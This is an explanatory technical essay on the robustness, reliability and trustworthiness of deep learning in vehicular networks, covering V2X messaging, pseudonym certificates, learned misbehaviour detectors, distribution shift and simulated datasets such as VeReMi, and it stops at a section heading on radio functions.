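# Why the robustness, reliability and trustworthiness of deep learning in dynamic vehicular networks are hard to guarantee

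## Vehicular networks, their learned components, and what a guarantee must cover

A vehicular network consists of vehicles, roadside units and servers that exchange data by radio while the vehicles move. Researchers also call it a vehicular ad hoc network (VANET) or the Internet of Vehicles. The communication is called V2X, short for vehicle-to-everything, where "everything" means other vehicles, roadside units, pedestrians and the wider network. Its purpose is to inform a driver or driving system about things the vehicle's own sensors cannot see, such as a broken-down car behind a bend.

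Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, enters such a network in several places. It can help to find false messages, merge what several vehicles see, train common models across a fleet, and control traffic or radio channels. Guaranteeing that these learned parts work is hard, and much of the difficulty comes from the network around them, whose members, links and traffic change from one second to the next. (The wiring inside a single car, over which its control units exchange commands, is a separate subject with its own attacks and its own literature.)

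### Who talks to whom

Talpur and Gurusamy (2021), in *Machine Learning for Security in Vehicular Networks*, describe the usual layout of a vehicular network. Each vehicle carries an on-board unit that has a radio and senses speed, position and nearby objects. Roadside units and cellular base stations connect the vehicles to servers through a backbone network. A trusted authority decides which vehicles may register. Vehicles communicate with one another directly over short-range radio and use the cellular network where no roadside unit is nearby.

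In Europe the two routes can carry the same content. *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe* (Böhm, 2025) describes a scheme in which operators broadcast a message locally and also publish it on internet servers called brokers, with the same identifier and a security header. C-ITS (cooperative intelligent transport systems) is the official European term, and the legal definition Böhm quotes describes users exchanging trusted messages "without any prior knowledge of each other". A car on a motorway therefore takes safety information from strangers, whereas most secure systems start from a list of known users.

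The basic unit of this traffic is the awareness message, a short signed broadcast of a vehicle's position, speed and heading, sent up to ten times a second. Europeans call it a CAM and Americans a BSM. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the American version, which also carries the time and the vehicle's recent path. The receiver verifies the signature and then decides whether to warn the driver.

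Two strangers do not have long to get acquainted. Take two cars that approach each other at 30 m/s each (108 km/h), with radios that reach 300 m. Contact starts when they are 300 m apart and ends when they are 300 m apart again on the other side, so they cover 600 m of relative distance at a relative speed of 60 m/s:

$$\frac{300 + 300}{30 + 30} = 10 \text{ seconds}$$

Each car can receive at most about 100 awareness messages from the other, and only the first 50 arrive before the cars pass, while a warning could still help. A car that drives past a roadside unit at the same speed has 20 seconds of contact, and two cars that travel the same way and differ by 2 m/s have five minutes. Neacsu's *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe* gives a range of up to 800 m for Volkswagen's system, which would allow the oncoming cars about 27 seconds. These are all ideal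 values, which buildings and lost packets reduce. A defence that needs a minute of observation may therefore work well on the car ahead but have too little time to work on the oncoming one.

### Signatures and changing names

A digital signature lets the receiver check that the holder of a certain private key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. The receiver must also know which keys to trust, and a public-key infrastructure provides a chain of certificates for this purpose. A root authority certifies intermediate authorities, which certify the authorities that issue certificates to vehicles. The receiver follows the chain up to a root that it already trusts.

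Vehicles sign their messages with pseudonym certificates, short-lived credentials that prove a sender is authorised without revealing which vehicle it is. An ordinary certificate would name its holder, which would make a car that broadcasts its position ten times a second very easy to track. According to *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2009), a pseudonym certificate contains an identifier of the issuing authority, a lifetime, a public key and the authority's signature. In *SECMACE* (2017), the receiver verifies the pseudonym first and then the message. The system keeps a mapping from pseudonyms to long-term identities so that the authorities can hold a vehicle to account.

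In an early American field trial, each certificate covered five minutes, so a car needed 105,120 a year, most of them for times when it was parked. Brecht and colleagues designed a system for a whole country that instead gives each car at least 20 certificates valid for the same week, and the car switches among them, for instance every five minutes. For 300 million vehicles, this still requires about 300 billion certificates a year, while the largest existing infrastructure of this kind, for payment cards, issues a few billion. Separate organisations run the parts of the system, and at least two of them would have to collude to track a car.

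A compromised car with twenty certificates valid at once can pose as several cars, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Frequent switching between certificates also makes it hard for neighbours to build up a reputation for any one car.

A signature cannot show whether a message's content is true. Talpur and Gurusamy note that authentication in general does not show whether a transmitted value is spoofed or real. An insider attacker, who holds valid credentials, can send false positions with valid signatures. (Brecht and colleagues use "inside attacker" differently, for a person within the credential system who might track drivers.) Brecht and colleagues do list "authenticated bogus messages" among the attacks that the system must counter. They propose detecting the senders and revoking their credentials, but they left the detection algorithms to work that was still under way at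 the time.

### Where deep learning comes in

Misbehaviour detection addresses that gap by checking whether the content of an authenticated message is plausible and consistent. A fixed rule can reject a message claiming that a car moved 100 m in a tenth of a second, while learned detectors look for subtler patterns across a sequence of messages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) proposes a detector for incomplete message streams that learns its decisions from rewards. It claims that no earlier work had treated deliberately caused gaps in the stream as an attack on such models. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) argues that detection techniques are plentiful and that the bottleneck is a shortage of architectures that can run them within a 100-millisecond message cycle without suppressing genuine alerts.

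A second use is collaborative perception, which combines sensor data or model outputs from several vehicles into one picture of the surroundings. It lets each vehicle perceive objects that are farther away or hidden by parked lorries and buildings, the two benefits that *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists first. The methods differ in what the vehicles send.

In early fusion, vehicles send raw sensor data, such as lidar (laser scanner) point clouds, and a single network processes the combined data. This keeps the most information but needs more bandwidth than current V2X radio offers (Mehr, Gohari and colleagues, 2026, *SimBEV2X*). *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025) adds that early fusion is sensitive to delay and to errors in the vehicles' estimates of their own position and orientation.

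In intermediate fusion, each vehicle runs the first part of a neural network, the feature extractor, on its own data and sends the resulting feature maps. These are grids of numbers that encode what the network has extracted so far. The receiver merges them with its own maps and runs the rest of the network. Most current research uses this method, and Mehr and colleagues say it performs better than either alternative. But it assumes that every participant uses the same feature extractor. If two manufacturers use different ones, the numbers do not mean the same thing, and performance drops sharply.

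Late fusion is the least demanding approach. Each vehicle completes its own detection and sends only the result, usually a list of boxes around objects. The messages are small, and each vehicle can use any detection model. However, the receiver cannot see the evidence that produced a box.

The third use is federated learning, which trains a shared model from updates that each participant computes on its own data, without pooling the data. A car that has encountered an unusual traffic pattern can improve the fleet's detector without uploading records of its journeys. In *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, a cloud server refines the detection models this way and occasionally sends new weights to the vehicles, outside the loop that checks individual messages.

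The last group is control. Talpur and Gurusamy's list of applications from earlier surveys includes traffic signals, vehicle steering and speed, routing, congestion control and radio spectrum allocation. Many of these use deep reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. An error here, unlike a detector's wrong label, changes the traffic or radio channel that the model observes next.

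### What is on the road in 2026

Production cars already exchange these messages. Böhm counts 2.5 million equipped vehicles and about 3,000 roadside units in Europe. According to Neacsu, Volkswagen has produced around 2.3 million cars with the capability, so it probably accounts for most of the European total. The cars use the messages only to warn the driver and, in some configurations, to have the adaptive cruise control slow the car before a traffic jam comes into view.

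China has installed far more roadside units than Europe, but few of its vehicles can communicate with them. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) reports over 11,000 roadside units in China and full coverage in 20 cities, but the technology in only about 4% of vehicles in 2025. In the United States, USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026) describes three federally funded sites that had to demonstrate operational readiness. Two had held their demonstrations by August, which included red-light warnings and priority for emergency vehicles.

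Almost all the deep learning across vehicles described above is at an earlier stage. For collaborative perception, ETSI's standard *Collective Perception Service* (2023) fixes the format and handling of messages about a vehicle's surroundings. The industry association 5GAA reports a road demonstration that used camera and sensor data from other vehicles to alert drivers at an obstructed junction, and it expects mass deployment of the necessary 5G radio to begin between 2026 and 2029. Intermediate fusion is further from deployment. Mehr and colleagues list the main datasets for research on cooperative perception, and the real-world ones are small. One came from two instrumented cars, and a later one added two roadside units at a single intersection. Their own dataset is far larger, with up to eight connected vehicles per scene, but it comes from the CARLA driving simulator.

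Learned misbehaviour detection and federated learning between vehicles have no known deployment. The evidence for them consists of research proposals, though a manufacturer could be running a learned plausibility check without disclosing it. Cooperative driving, in which automated vehicles plan manoeuvres together, was at the prototype stage in the United States, where USDOT was inviting proposals until 28 September 2026 to build and test a prototype, with up to $5 million in total for all awardees. There is little field experience even with the simpler services. At a congress in April 2026, Martina Ferrara Snider of the transport partnership ERTICO called the current pilots fragmented and too small to show how solutions behave in real conditions, Traffic Technology Today reported.

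### Three properties that a guarantee might claim

People who ask whether such a system is "safe to rely on" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not always evidence for another.

Robustness means keeping outputs correct under a stated set of input changes, accidental or malicious. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input that it handles correctly, and $S(x)$ for the set of changed versions of $x$ that someone has agreed to consider. The model is robust at $x$ if

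$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ in } S(x).$$

The condition covers every member of the set $S$, including the worst one, however rare, but nothing outside it. Its usefulness therefore depends largely on who chose $S$ and why. For example, "all positions within one metre of the reported one" is easy to write down but may not reflect the errors and false reports that actually occur.

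Reliability is the probability of correct operation over a stated time and set of conditions. Here the average counts. If $D$ is the operating distribution, the mix of roads, weather, traffic and lost messages that the system will meet, then the probability of failure on a single input is

$$p = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x) \neq y\,],$$

with $y$ as the correct answer. The stated time matters because a vehicle judges so many inputs. A car with 50 neighbours, each sending ten messages a second, judges 1.8 million messages an hour. A detector that wrongly flags one genuine message in 100,000 would raise 18 false flags in that hour. In the risk assessment that Brecht and colleagues report, the main danger was that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings, so a failure rate that looks tiny per message could defeat the purpose of the network.

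A system can be robust without being reliable. Suppose someone proves that a misbehaviour detector's verdict never changes when a reported position moves by up to one metre. The detector is then used on a street between tall buildings, where reflected satellite signals shift honest cars' reported positions by ten metres, and it flags those cars all day. The proof is still valid, because it covers only shifts of up to one metre.

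Trustworthiness is the degree to which evidence justifies relying on a system for a stated purpose. Two identical detectors are equally reliable, but an operator has good reason to use only the one with documented trials on comparable roads. Trustworthiness also depends on the purpose. The American risk assessment found that false messages posed no direct danger to life, but it assumed that received messages would only trigger driver warnings and never control the car. Volkswagen's cruise control already goes beyond that assumption in the configurations Neacsu describes. The European systems are different and may have their own safeguards, but the American conclusion does not automatically apply to them.

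### What the guarantee takes for granted

Attackers can target a learned component with adversarial examples or by poisoning. An adversarial example is an input with a deliberate, often small, change that makes a trained model err. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (Qayyum, Usama and colleagues, 2019) cites successful physical attacks of this kind on the vision systems of autonomous cars. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data or the updates from which the model learns. In a vehicular network, an insider attacker may do both with the same false messages, because neighbours' detectors take them as input and the next version of those detectors may be trained on them.

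A guarantee against such attacks, or against plain accidents, holds only under assumptions. Most guarantees need some version of these five:

1. The data in use resemble the training data. Qayyum and colleagues call this assumption flawed for real-world applications in general, and vehicular networks give it particular trouble because growth of the network is itself a change in the data. TechInsights expects the equipped share of Chinese vehicles to rise from about 4% to about 25% by 2030. If equipped cars were spread evenly, the chance that two cars that meet can talk to each other would go from 0.16% to 6.25%, a factor of almost 40. A model trained on the sparse traffic of 2025 would meet a very different stream of messages.
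2. The participants are known, or at least their number is. Rules that outvote malicious participants need to know how many there could be, and a car with twenty valid names upsets the count.
3. The attacker is bounded. A typical proof lets the attacker change an input by at most a certain amount, or control at most a certain share of the participants. A valid certificate imposes no such limit on the values that its holder may sign.
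4. Inputs arrive in time. Among the limitations of short-range vehicular radio, Qayyum and colleagues list short-lived connections to infrastructure and waiting times for the channel that have no upper bound. At a closing speed of 60 m/s, a position that is 200 milliseconds old is wrong by 12 metres relative to the receiver.
5. The system stays the same after testing. Cars remain in use for 11 to 16 years, by the figure that a Toyota engineer gave at the April 2026 congress, and their software changes many times along the way. So does the network: the law firm Covington & Burling describes an American order that gave the older short-range radio technology two years to make way for its cellular successor. A neighbour's update can also change a car's inputs while the car's own software stays exactly as its engineers tested it.

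A factory robot behind a fence can come close to meeting all five. But for a car driving among unfamiliar vehicles, any of the five can fail during an ordinary journey, and several can fail together. Heavy traffic, for example, brings unfamiliar data, unfamiliar senders and a congested channel all at once.

### The claim in the 2024 review

Jain, Tihanyi and Ferrag (2024), in their literature review *Securing Tomorrow's Smart Cities*, emphasise how complex it is to ensure robustness, reliability and trustworthiness in deep learning for the Internet of Vehicles. They attribute this to the "dynamic and interconnected nature of vehicular networks". By interconnection they mainly mean that more links create more dependencies and a larger attack surface. Under dynamics they mention data lost or corrupted in transmission, the need for real-time decisions, and models that engineers train in one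 setting and then adapt to another.

Their remedies for the models include adversarial training, which mixes deliberately perturbed inputs into the training data, along with input preprocessing, regularisation and ensembles. They also call for testing on diverse and hostile inputs, formal verification, and estimates of how uncertain a model is about its output. For the system around the models, they propose encryption, digital certificates, access control, intrusion detection and secure over-the-air software updates. To protect personal data, they suggest federated learning, differential privacy (which adds calibrated noise so that results reveal little about any one person) and homomorphic encryption (which allows computation on data that stay encrypted).

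These measures are sensible, and the claim about dynamic networks is very likely right, but the review asserts it more than demonstrates it. Jain and colleagues ran no experiments and report no comparison between a model in a fixed network and the same model among moving vehicles, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difficulty comes from movement and how much any neural network would have. They define robustness as the ability to maintain "performance and reliability" under adversarial inputs. This definition makes reliability part of robustness, although the two are meant to be separate properties, and it does not specify the set of changes a model must withstand. Much of the future research they discuss concerns computer vision on connected devices in general.

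The remedies also look weaker when checked against the five assumptions. Certificates keep outsiders out but do not stop insiders from signing false content, although the review does mention insiders. Formal verification covers only the model that engineers verified, and the next over-the-air update may replace it. Jain and colleagues rightly ask for continuous monitoring of models that move between settings, but they do not say what to measure or how a vehicle should respond to a bad result. The review presents federated learning as a way to protect privacy, but this method also lets dishonest cars contribute to the common model.

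## Detectors meet traffic and attacks they were not trained on

A guarantee for a learned misbehaviour detector assumes that the data it receives in use resemble its training data. Researchers can test this assumption fairly easily by training a detector on one road, city or set of attacks, running it on another, and comparing the scores. The tests so far use simulated traffic, and their results range from a loss of one or two points to half of the attacks missed.

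### From message to alarm

*Physics Joins AI* (Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a small detector that runs on the receiving vehicle and sorts awareness messages by sender. For each new message, it takes the sender's latest five and subtracts the first from each of the other four, which gives four rows of differences in time, position, speed and acceleration. These differences are the features, the numbers the classifier uses as input. A car that accelerates from rest at 1 m/s² and sends one message a second produces position differences of 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 8 metres on any street. The subtraction matters because all the training data come from Luxembourg, and a network trained on raw coordinates could learn the peculiarities of particular streets there.

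A neural network with about 39,000 parameters turns the differences into nine scores, one for "genuine" and one for each of eight kinds of misbehaviour. It runs ten times on the same input, each time with a random tenth of the outputs of two layers switched off, and the agreement among the ten results serves as a measure of confidence. Separately, hand-written physics rules predict the sender's new position and speed from its previous message and score the mismatch. The system then weights the two results by their confidence and raises an alarm if the combined score passes a threshold.

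The surrounding network affects detection from the first step. When a sender switches to a new pseudonym certificate, the receiver can no longer tell which earlier messages came from that sender, so the detector's five-message window has to fill again.

### Three ways for the data to change

Distribution shift means that the joint distribution $P(x,y)$ of the features $x$ and the correct label $y$ ("genuine" or "false") differs between training and use. It can differ in several ways.

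The distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, may change while the right label for each input stays the same, as happens in traffic every day. *VeReMi* (Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) has become the standard simulated dataset for misbehaviour detection. Its cars average 24.4 m/s at 3 a.m. and 12.8 m/s at 7 a.m. in the same part of the same city. A detector trained on rush-hour traffic has few examples of honest cars travelling at 30 m/s, the median speed at night.

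The class frequencies $P(y)$ may change, so that attacks become rarer or more common while each kind of message looks the same as before. Attacks make up a large share of research datasets. In VeReMi, up to 30% of the vehicles are attackers. A labelled table of its successor, *VeReMi_Extension*, has 3.19 million messages, about 40% of them false, and *Privacy-Preserving Intrusion Detection in Software-defined VANET using Federated Learning with BERT* (2024) resampled VeReMi to 50,000 genuine messages and about 150,000 false ones. Nobody knows the share of attacks on real roads, but it is presumably far smaller. Van der Heijden and colleagues, who created VeReMi, warn that the prevalence of attackers in a dataset does not generalise.

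This matters for precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of messages is false, and the detector catches a fraction $r$ of these and wrongly flags a fraction $q$ of the genuine ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,q}.$$

A detector that catches $r = 95\%$ of false messages and wrongly flags $q = 1\%$ of genuine ones has a precision of 97.6% when 30% of messages are false. When one message in 1,000 is false, its precision falls to 8.7%, so more than nine in ten alarms are mistaken.

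Finally, the relation between input and label, $P(y \mid x)$, may change, so that the same input should get a different label. In VeReMi's "eventual stop" attack, a moving car starts reporting that it has stopped. Ghiro and colleagues point out that the dataset contains no parked vehicles, so a detector can learn that a long run of identical positions with zero speed means an attack. On a street where parked cars keep transmitting, the same features would usually come from an honest sender.

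### One false alarm every two seconds

Take again the car with 50 neighbours that each send ten messages a second, this time with a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine messages:

$$50 \times 10 \times 0.001 = 0.5 \text{ false alarms per second}$$

That is one false alarm every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour, with no attacker nearby. On VeReMi, Ghiro and colleagues' neural network flags 1.0% of genuine messages when used alone, which would mean five false alarms a second in this traffic. Their combined system accepts 100.0% of genuine messages, but that figure is rounded to one decimal place. The system could still flag up to 0.05% of them, which would mean a false alarm as often as every four seconds.

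An obvious remedy is to wait for three flags in a row from the same sender, but this helps less than it would if errors were independent. Three independent errors in a row would happen by chance about once in a billion messages, or once every 23 days in the example. But a car whose satellite position is wrong because of reflections from tall buildings will look suspicious in message after message, so the three-flag rule hardly helps with it. Van der Heijden and colleagues measured how evenly errors fall on the receiving vehicles, using the Gini index that economists apply to incomes. False positives were very unequally distributed for one simple rule, which checks whether a sender has moved far enough.

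### What a test score says about another road

In 2010 the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound on how much worse a classifier can do on new data, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. Let $S$ be the distribution of the training data and $T$ the distribution in use, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a detector $h$ on each. Then

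$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The middle term, $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$, measures the divergence between training data and data in use. Any two detectors that the chosen type of model could produce disagree at some rate on training data and at some rate on data in use. The term is the largest gap between these two rates over all such pairs. The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of training error and error in use that any single detector of this type can achieve. The detector that achieves it is $h^*$.

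The proof starts from the fact that, in use, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Moving from $T$ to $S$ changes their rate of disagreement by at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$. On the training data they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these gives the bound.

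Suppose that a detector has a training error of 1% and that $\lambda$ is 2%. If the divergence term is 0.4, the theorem only bounds the detector's error in use at 43%, which is too loose to be useful. If the term is close to 1, the bound is uninformative, since no error rate exceeds 1. Large values are realistic for flexible models. A network that receives raw coordinates can distinguish one city from another perfectly, so two versions of it may agree everywhere in Luxembourg and disagree everywhere else. The term then reaches its maximum of 1. Subtracting positions, as Ghiro and colleagues do, can shrink the term.

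The bound guarantees nothing until someone bounds the divergence, which takes data from $T$. Unlabelled recordings are enough to estimate the divergence for a road where cars have already driven, but nobody has recordings of next year's traffic or of an attack that does not exist yet. The joint error is harder to estimate because that requires correct labels from the road. It can also be large when the divergence is small, as in the example of the parked cars, where identical features need opposite verdicts in the two settings and no single detector can be right in both. A detector may still do well where the bound gives no guarantee, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

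### Simulated Luxembourg, simulated Ingolstadt

Van der Heijden and colleagues built the VeReMi dataset because research groups had been testing their detectors on private simulations that others could not reproduce. A traffic simulator moves cars through a model of Luxembourg, a radio simulator determines which messages reach which cars, and each car logs the messages it receives. Attackers falsify their position in one of five ways: they report a fixed point, their true position plus a fixed offset, a random point, a random point near the car, or, after a period of normal behavior, a constant position as if they had stopped. Each attack is simulated five times at every combination of three attacker shares and three traffic densities, which gives 225 simulations of 100 seconds each.

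A separate file records where each car really was. According to *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024), researchers label each message by comparing it with this file. This method is easy and exact, but it is impossible to use on a real road.

The dataset is unbalanced across density settings, with 37.0 million of its 39.1 million message receptions coming from the morning rush hour. A detector trained on the full dataset therefore learns mostly from dense traffic. Within each simulation, all attackers use the same falsification.

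*VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) added sensor errors, pseudonym changes and more attacks, for a total of 19 attack types. The setting remained small. *MistralBSM* (2024) gives an area of 1.61 km² and a peak density of 67.4 vehicles per km², or about 109 vehicles at once. Some features of the data are also products of the simulation. Cars send one message every second, whereas the European standard bases the timing of messages on the car's movement. A simulated car can also turn 90 degrees in a tenth of a second. Ghiro and colleagues found that about 10% of pairs of consecutive messages imply implausible motion, such as a full reversal of direction. A network trained on these data may learn to accept such jumps as normal driving.

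The VeReMi paper warns against using its dataset, or even its simulation code, as the only basis for judging learned detectors, because "something as simple as a different speed limit on all roads" could affect their performance without anyone noticing.

The newest version, *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026), responds to several of these complaints. It moves the simulation to Ingolstadt, with urban and motorway traffic at 2 a.m. and 7 a.m. and cautious, normal and aggressive drivers. It includes 15 attacks, six of them new, including feigned braking and a reversed heading, and one vehicle in five is an attacker. Most usefully, it fixes the training, validation and test sets in advance and takes the test data from separate parts of the city, so that a detector cannot score well by memorising streets. The test set covers two hours of night traffic but only five minutes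 of rush hour, presumably so that dense traffic does not swamp the rest. Hermann and colleagues report that the attacks are harder to detect than those in the Extension.

A good score on NextGen would show only that a detector trained in one district of a simulated Ingolstadt works in another, against attacks it has already met in training. The attacks are also added after the messages are recorded, so receivers' reactions never change the later traffic, as Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) note in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*. Researchers could test detectors in another city with Shahriar's *MisbehaviorX*, which simulates attacks on Boston's road network.

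Comparing scores across these datasets requires checking the labels first, because the datasets define a false message differently. NextGen labels an attacker's message false only if it deviates significantly from the truth, whereas the usual labelling of the older data counts any mismatch with the true record as false. A small falsification can therefore be labelled "false" in one dataset and "legitimate" in another, and a detector trained on one and tested on the other would lose points because the definition changed.

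### Scores inside and outside the training set

Detectors often score very high within one dataset, but the scores depend partly on how researchers compute them. *FAST-IDS* (Devika S, Hari and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.9% accuracy at telling apart the 19 attack types of VeReMi Extension. The same model's recall (the share of true cases found) is 78.8%, so it mislabels roughly one attack in five, and its F1 score, which combines precision with recall, is 78.2%. The accuracy is probably higher because it averages 19 yes-or-no questions, one for each type. A message that the model puts in the wrong class then causes two wrong answers and 17 right ones. With the reported recall, this calculation gives an accuracy of 97.8%, almost exactly the published figure.

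Devika S and colleagues also trained a version of the model on the first nine attack types and tested it on the other ten. The model treats a message sequence as an unknown attack if it cannot reconstruct the sequence well. On average it recognised 85% of the unseen attacks. It recognised 100% of three types, but only 55% of another and 50% of delayed messages, in which the content is true but old. Even these results may overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers seem to have chosen its threshold for the best trade-off between known and unknown attacks, and a manufacturer cannot tune a threshold on attacks it has never encountered.

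A change of road or traffic density can have a milder effect. In *Sybil-TraceGuard*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models to detect a Sybil attack that fakes a traffic jam. The models classify each identity as a normal car, an attacker or a car that an attacker invented. They were trained on ten minutes of morning traffic on one road in VeReMi Extension, then tested on other roads nearby and on the same road in the afternoon. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, in per cent.

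| Model | Same road, morning | Other roads | Same road, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBOD (decision trees) | 82.3 | 73.4 | 66.8 |
| Transformer | 93.4 | 92.5 | 91.3 |
| BiLSTM (recurrent network) | 93.7 | 92.9 | 88.5 |
| GCN-BiLSTM (graph and recurrent network) | 92.0 | 88.8 | 85.9 |
| Sybil-TraceGuard | 94.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 |

The paper's own model loses less than two points in either test and wrongly flags at most 0.15% of normal cases as attacks in the new settings. But an average such as macro-F1 can hide a failure in the class that matters most, the attackers. XGBOD's macro-F1 falls by 15.5 points in the afternoon, while the share of attackers it detects drops from 60.6% to 24.2%. The BiLSTM's macro-F1 falls by only 5.2 points, but the share it detects drops from 76.1% to 60.1%. The tests are also easy, since the roads are all in the same small part of the same simulated city and the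 attack software is identical throughout.

Ghiro and colleagues trained the learned part of their detector only on Luxembourg city traffic, with one message a second. They then tested the detector in a simulated motorway platoon, a line of four cars that follow each other closely by radio, with ten messages a second. Without a defence, three of the eight kinds of misbehaviour led to a collision in every run. With the detector and a protocol for breaking up the platoon, none of these three did. The detector missed some replayed messages, and a few collisions remained. This is probably the best evidence that a detector can still work in traffic very different from its training data. However, the result applies to the combined system, and the physics rules, which needed no training, may account for much of it. Collision counts also don't measure how often the detector would break up a platoon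 for no reason.

### When parts of the data are missing

Sedar and Kalalas, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, removed values from VeReMi messages to imitate faulty sensors and lost packets. Their detector receives a window of recent messages and its own recent decisions. Training penalizes it more for a missed attack than for a false alarm.

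On complete data, the new detector identifies the fixed-position attack with an F1 score of 0.98. When 20% of the values are missing at random, the score falls to 0.58. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, falls from 0.88 to 0.59 in the same test. The size of the drop depends strongly on the attack and on the pattern of missing values. For delayed messages, the new detector's score falls only from 0.82 to 0.78. When the missing values depend on the data itself, its score for the fixed-position attack stays at 0.91 or higher.

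Missing data does more harm when an attacker exploits it deliberately. Sedar and Kalalas assumed an attacker who knows the averages and spread of normal messages but nothing about the model's internals, and who hides false values where data would be missing anyway. They tested only one misbehaviour, random speeds. The attacker evaded the reinforcement-learning detector in 58 to 78% of attempts, while overall accuracy stayed between 0.88 and 0.93, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have seen little sign of the attack. XGBoost was much harder to evade, with evasion rates from below 1% to about 35%.

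The ranking reversed when the attacker suppressed information in otherwise complete data. XGBoost's F1 score fell from 0.98 to 0.83 under a moderate attack, while the reinforcement-learning detector still scored 0.93 under the strongest attack. Neither model is more robust in general, so choosing between them requires guessing what attackers will do.

### Noticing the change, or learning from it

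Drift detection compares recent data with a reference sample and warns when the difference becomes too large. Some methods compare only the inputs, so they need no labels. They can detect that traffic has become denser, but not whether this harms the detector, and they miss cases where an input's meaning changes but its frequency does not. Drift warnings are also hard to interpret in security because an attack itself changes the data. A hundred invented cars and a real traffic jam both produce many slow senders close together, and a drift warning does not distinguish between them.

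Other methods monitor the error rate, which is the quantity of interest, but they need labels. If the false alarm rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, a detector will raise about 20 false alarms instead of 10 on 10,000 genuine messages. The car in the earlier example receives 10,000 messages in 20 seconds, but it has no labels showing which ones were false.

Domain adaptation is meant to make the detector insensitive to the change. A common form trains the features so that training data and unlabelled data from the road become indistinguishable, which reduces the divergence in Ben-David's bound. This can backfire when the class frequencies differ. If the features match perfectly and 30% of the training messages are false, an accurate detector will flag about 30% of messages in training. It will also flag about 30% on the road, because its verdict depends only on the features. If only one message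 in 1,000 is false there, at least 29.9% of all messages are false alarms. The training has reduced the divergence but made the joint error large. Engineers can correct for the difference if they know the true share of attacks, but attackers decide that share and can change it at any time.

Continual learning goes further by updating the detector while it is in use. The first stage of Xu and colleagues' system does roughly this by grouping messages into clusters as they arrive, letting old clusters fade, and using a small set of labelled messages to decide which clusters are malicious. Its F1 scores lie between 95.6% and 98.6% on four attacks. The second stage does not update itself in use, but it also needs few labels. Its macro-F1 is 94.1% with 5% of the data labelled and 95.3% with 40% labelled. These results are good evidence that the system can work with few labels, but they do not show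 that it can handle late or wrong ones, because the simulator supplied correct labels from the same ten minutes of traffic.

A car can use its own camera to check the few claims that concern places it can see. Labels for other claims would have to come from an authority that investigates reports, and by then the sender is gone and the traffic has changed. These labels are also biased, because investigators look into senders that detectors have reported. An attack that every detector misses produces no reports and therefore no labels, so the next version of the detector misses it too.

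The detector could use its own verdicts as labels instead. Then anyone whose messages it accepts has some influence on what it will accept later. Imagine a detector that keeps a running estimate of normal position error, and let each accepted message shift this estimate by at most 2 centimetres. An oncoming car that sends 100 messages could move it by 2 metres at most. A car that stays nearby for five minutes sends 3,000 messages and could move it by up to 60 metres, if honest neighbours did not pull it back. The four attacks in Xu and colleagues' experiments are fixed programs, and none of them tries to steer the clusters. (Detectors that many vehicles train jointly extend this influence to cars that never met the attacker.)

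Engineers can limit the damage by capping the speed of updates, keeping an untouched copy of the original detector, and testing each new version on a fixed set of known attacks. Updating with these precautions suits slow changes, such as the growing share of equipped cars, because people have months to collect and check labels. For changes that happen within minutes, such as leaving a motorway for a city, training on both settings beforehand is safer. Neither approach suits a new attack, because it can spread faster than people can label it and no earlier training set contains it.

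## Fast-changing radio links and late messages

Traffic changes over minutes, but the radio channel between two cars can change in less than a millisecond. The channel is everything that happens to a signal on its way, such as how much each frequency weakens. A receiver has to estimate these effects and undo them before it can read a message. If it fails, the signature check and the misbehaviour detector have no message to check.

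Movement shifts the frequency of a received signal, which physicists call the Doppler effect. For a car that drives at 30 m/s towards a roadside unit and uses the 5.9 GHz band of V2X radio, the shift is the speed times the carrier frequency, divided by the speed of light:

$$f_D = \frac{v f_c}{c} = \frac{30 \times 5.9 \times 10^9}{3 \times 10^8} = 590 \text{ Hz}$$

For two cars approaching each other at this speed, the shift doubles to 1,180 Hz. The signal also bounces off lorries, signs and walls, and each copy arrives from a different angle with its own shift, which is harder for a receiver to correct than a single constant shift. The copies reinforce one another at some spots and cancel at others. The wavelength is about 5 cm, so moving 2.5 cm, which takes 0.85 milliseconds, can be enough to go from a strong signal to a weak one. By a common rule of thumb, the channel stays roughly constant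 for $0.42/f_D$, which is 0.7 milliseconds for the car and the roadside unit and 0.36 milliseconds for the oncoming cars.

### Learned radio functions at unfamiliar sites

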